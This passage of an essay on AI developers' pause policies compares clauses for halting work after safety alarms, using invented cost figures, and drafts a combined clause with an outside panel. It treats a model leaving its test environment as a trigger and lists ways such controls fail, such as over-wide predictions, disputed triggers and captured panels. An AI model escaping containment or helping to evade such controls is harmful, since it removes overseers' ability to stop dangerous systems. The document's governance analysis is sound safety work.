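| Outcome commitment | 126 | 142 | 176 | 232 |
| Text amended after the first harm | 151 | 154 | 160 | 170 |

Pausing on every alarm is the best policy when a pause is cheap and the worst when it is very expensive. When a pause costs 20, the five pauses cancel the developer's whole gain from stopping one danger. Good judgement becomes more valuable as pauses cost more, because a decider who has it can avoid most needless pauses. When pauses are very expensive, the cheapest course is to wait for something to go wrong and learn from it.

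A developer can reduce the loss from pausing by pausing less of its work. Anthropic's November pause applied to the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco. OpenAI stopped research runs after the Hugging Face incident, then reviewed them one at a time to see which could safely resume. It prioritized moving safety research into its new, more secure environments. If narrower pauses reduce the loss from 20 to 8, pausing on every alarm goes from no better than the list to slightly better than any other clause in the table.

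Whether a pause looks worthwhile also depends on whose costs are counted. The developer bears much of the cost of a pause, but the public would bear most of the harm. A developer that puts the cost of a pause at 40 when the cost to society is 8 will sincerely conclude that waiting is best.

### If the first harm cannot be undone

The table makes waiting look attractive because every harm in it costs 100 and life goes on afterwards. Suppose instead that one of the two dangers, equally likely to be either, would do irreversible damage worth 10,000. The cost of pausing now hardly matters, and the best clause is the one most likely to stop that danger:

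| Clause | Chance of stopping the irreversible harm |
|---|---|
| Pause on every alarm | 50% |
| Outcome commitment | 40% |
| A decider rules on each alarm | 30% |
| Text amended after the first harm | 25% |
| Listed dangers only | 0% |

The amended text stops the irreversible harm only if the milder harm comes first and is of the same kind, because otherwise the developer has nothing to learn from until it is too late. Even if each pause cost 40, the ten-percentage-point gap between the automatic pause and the outcome commitment would be worth 1,000, far more than the difference in their pause costs.

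If both dangers were irreversible, the alarm would not be enough, because one of them never sets it off. The outcome commitment would stop both only 16% of the time, assuming it detects each one independently. A developer that paused on every alarm and also had to make a safety argument for every model would stop both 40% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because a model that behaves exactly as predicted will tend to look safe to the people writing the argument too. Even so, the comparison supports combining clauses that fail in different ways.

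### A combined clause

The following draft uses a cautious default to gain time and an outside panel to decide what happens next:

> 1. This clause applies if a model leaves its test environment, if its results fall outside a range the company recorded before testing, or if an employee or outside reviewer reports a credible route to severe harm that this framework does not cover.
> 2. Staff will pause the activity within 30 minutes. The company will not release the model or widen its use, and it will warn anyone outside the company who is in danger or could fix the problem.
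> 3. Three people named in this framework, and not chosen by the company, will decide whether work may resume and on what conditions.
> 4. They will decide within 30 days. If they do not, the pause continues and they must publicly explain the delay.
> 5. They will publish their reasons within 14 days of the decision, leaving out only details that could help someone cause harm.
> 6. Six months later, a reviewer who took no part in the decision will publish an assessment of it. The company will then add the danger to this framework or explain why it has not.

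In the invented example, suppose the panel can end a pause early for a false alarm, which reduces the loss from that pause from 8 to 2. If the panel always recognises false alarms and keeps the dangerous model on hold with probability *q*, the total loss is 210 − 94*q*. This is lower than the loss from a full pause on every alarm only if *q* is above about 0.74, which is almost the same condition as for a decider who acts without a pause.

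The combined clause is therefore better only if it improves the panel's judgement. There is some reason to expect that it would. The staff who dealt with the June alert had to find a reason to interrupt work already under way, whereas under the combined clause the developer would have to persuade the panel to let work resume. The panel would also have up to 30 days to study the stopped model. If this raised *q* from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss would fall from about 154 to 125.

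Reports from employees and reviewers are meant to catch dangerous models that don't set off the alarm, but they will also produce more false alarms. In the example, five extra false alarms would add 10 to the losses, which is worth accepting if the reports raise the chance of stopping the other danger by about 11 percentage points.

### How the combined clause could fail

A developer could avoid the trigger by predicting very wide ranges. If it records that a model will solve between 0% and 95% of a set of problems, the result is unlikely to surprise it. Outsiders can detect this over time. If each range is supposed to contain the result 80% of the time, 30 independent results should all fall inside their ranges only about once in 800 times, so a developer with such a record is making its ranges too wide. Recording predictions should add little work. Under OpenAI's framework, staff already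 decide before testing which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold.

Staff could also decide that a trigger has not occurred. People might argue over even a seemingly clear trigger, such as "leaves its test environment", if a model sends a single request through an approved server or posts on a message board inside the company's own network. The clause should require staff to pause while they argue.

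The panel might not be independent for long. OpenAI's executives appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. A panel on those terms could not hold up a launch that the executives wanted. But a panel of outsiders might not understand what it was looking at. In November OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. People with such access would make well-informed panel members, but there are few of them, and METR already has a team at Anthropic. If the same few experts judged every leading developer, a shared blind spot could affect the whole industry.

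Published reasons can be late or uninformative. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed its own deadline for explaining how Mythos Preview changed its assessment of risk. The argument depends partly on when a model that only selected partners can use counts as "publicly deployed". A deadline set a fixed number of days after the panel's decision leaves less room for such disputes. Sometimes publishing the reasons will be dangerous, as a full account of the cryptographic weaknesses would have been. The panel could then announce at once that it had made a decision, and publish the details after the people at risk had protected themselves.

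The later review may be biased against caution. Suppose the developer pauses five models in the example and removes the danger from the one that had it. Six months later, the reviewer sees five pauses and no disasters from the paused models, but a loss of 100 from the other dangerous model, which the developer never paused. The clause will look as if it caused needless delays and failed to prevent the only loss. To correct for this, the reviewer should judge each decision by what the panel knew at the time, and have someone test in a secure setting what the paused model would have done.

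A developer could also delete the clause when it becomes inconvenient. Requiring the panel's consent to any loosening would prevent this, as long as the developer could not remove that requirement in the same amendment. A 90-day wait before any loosening would be weaker but still useful, because the developer would probably have to announce the change before it knew whether its next model would set off the alarm.
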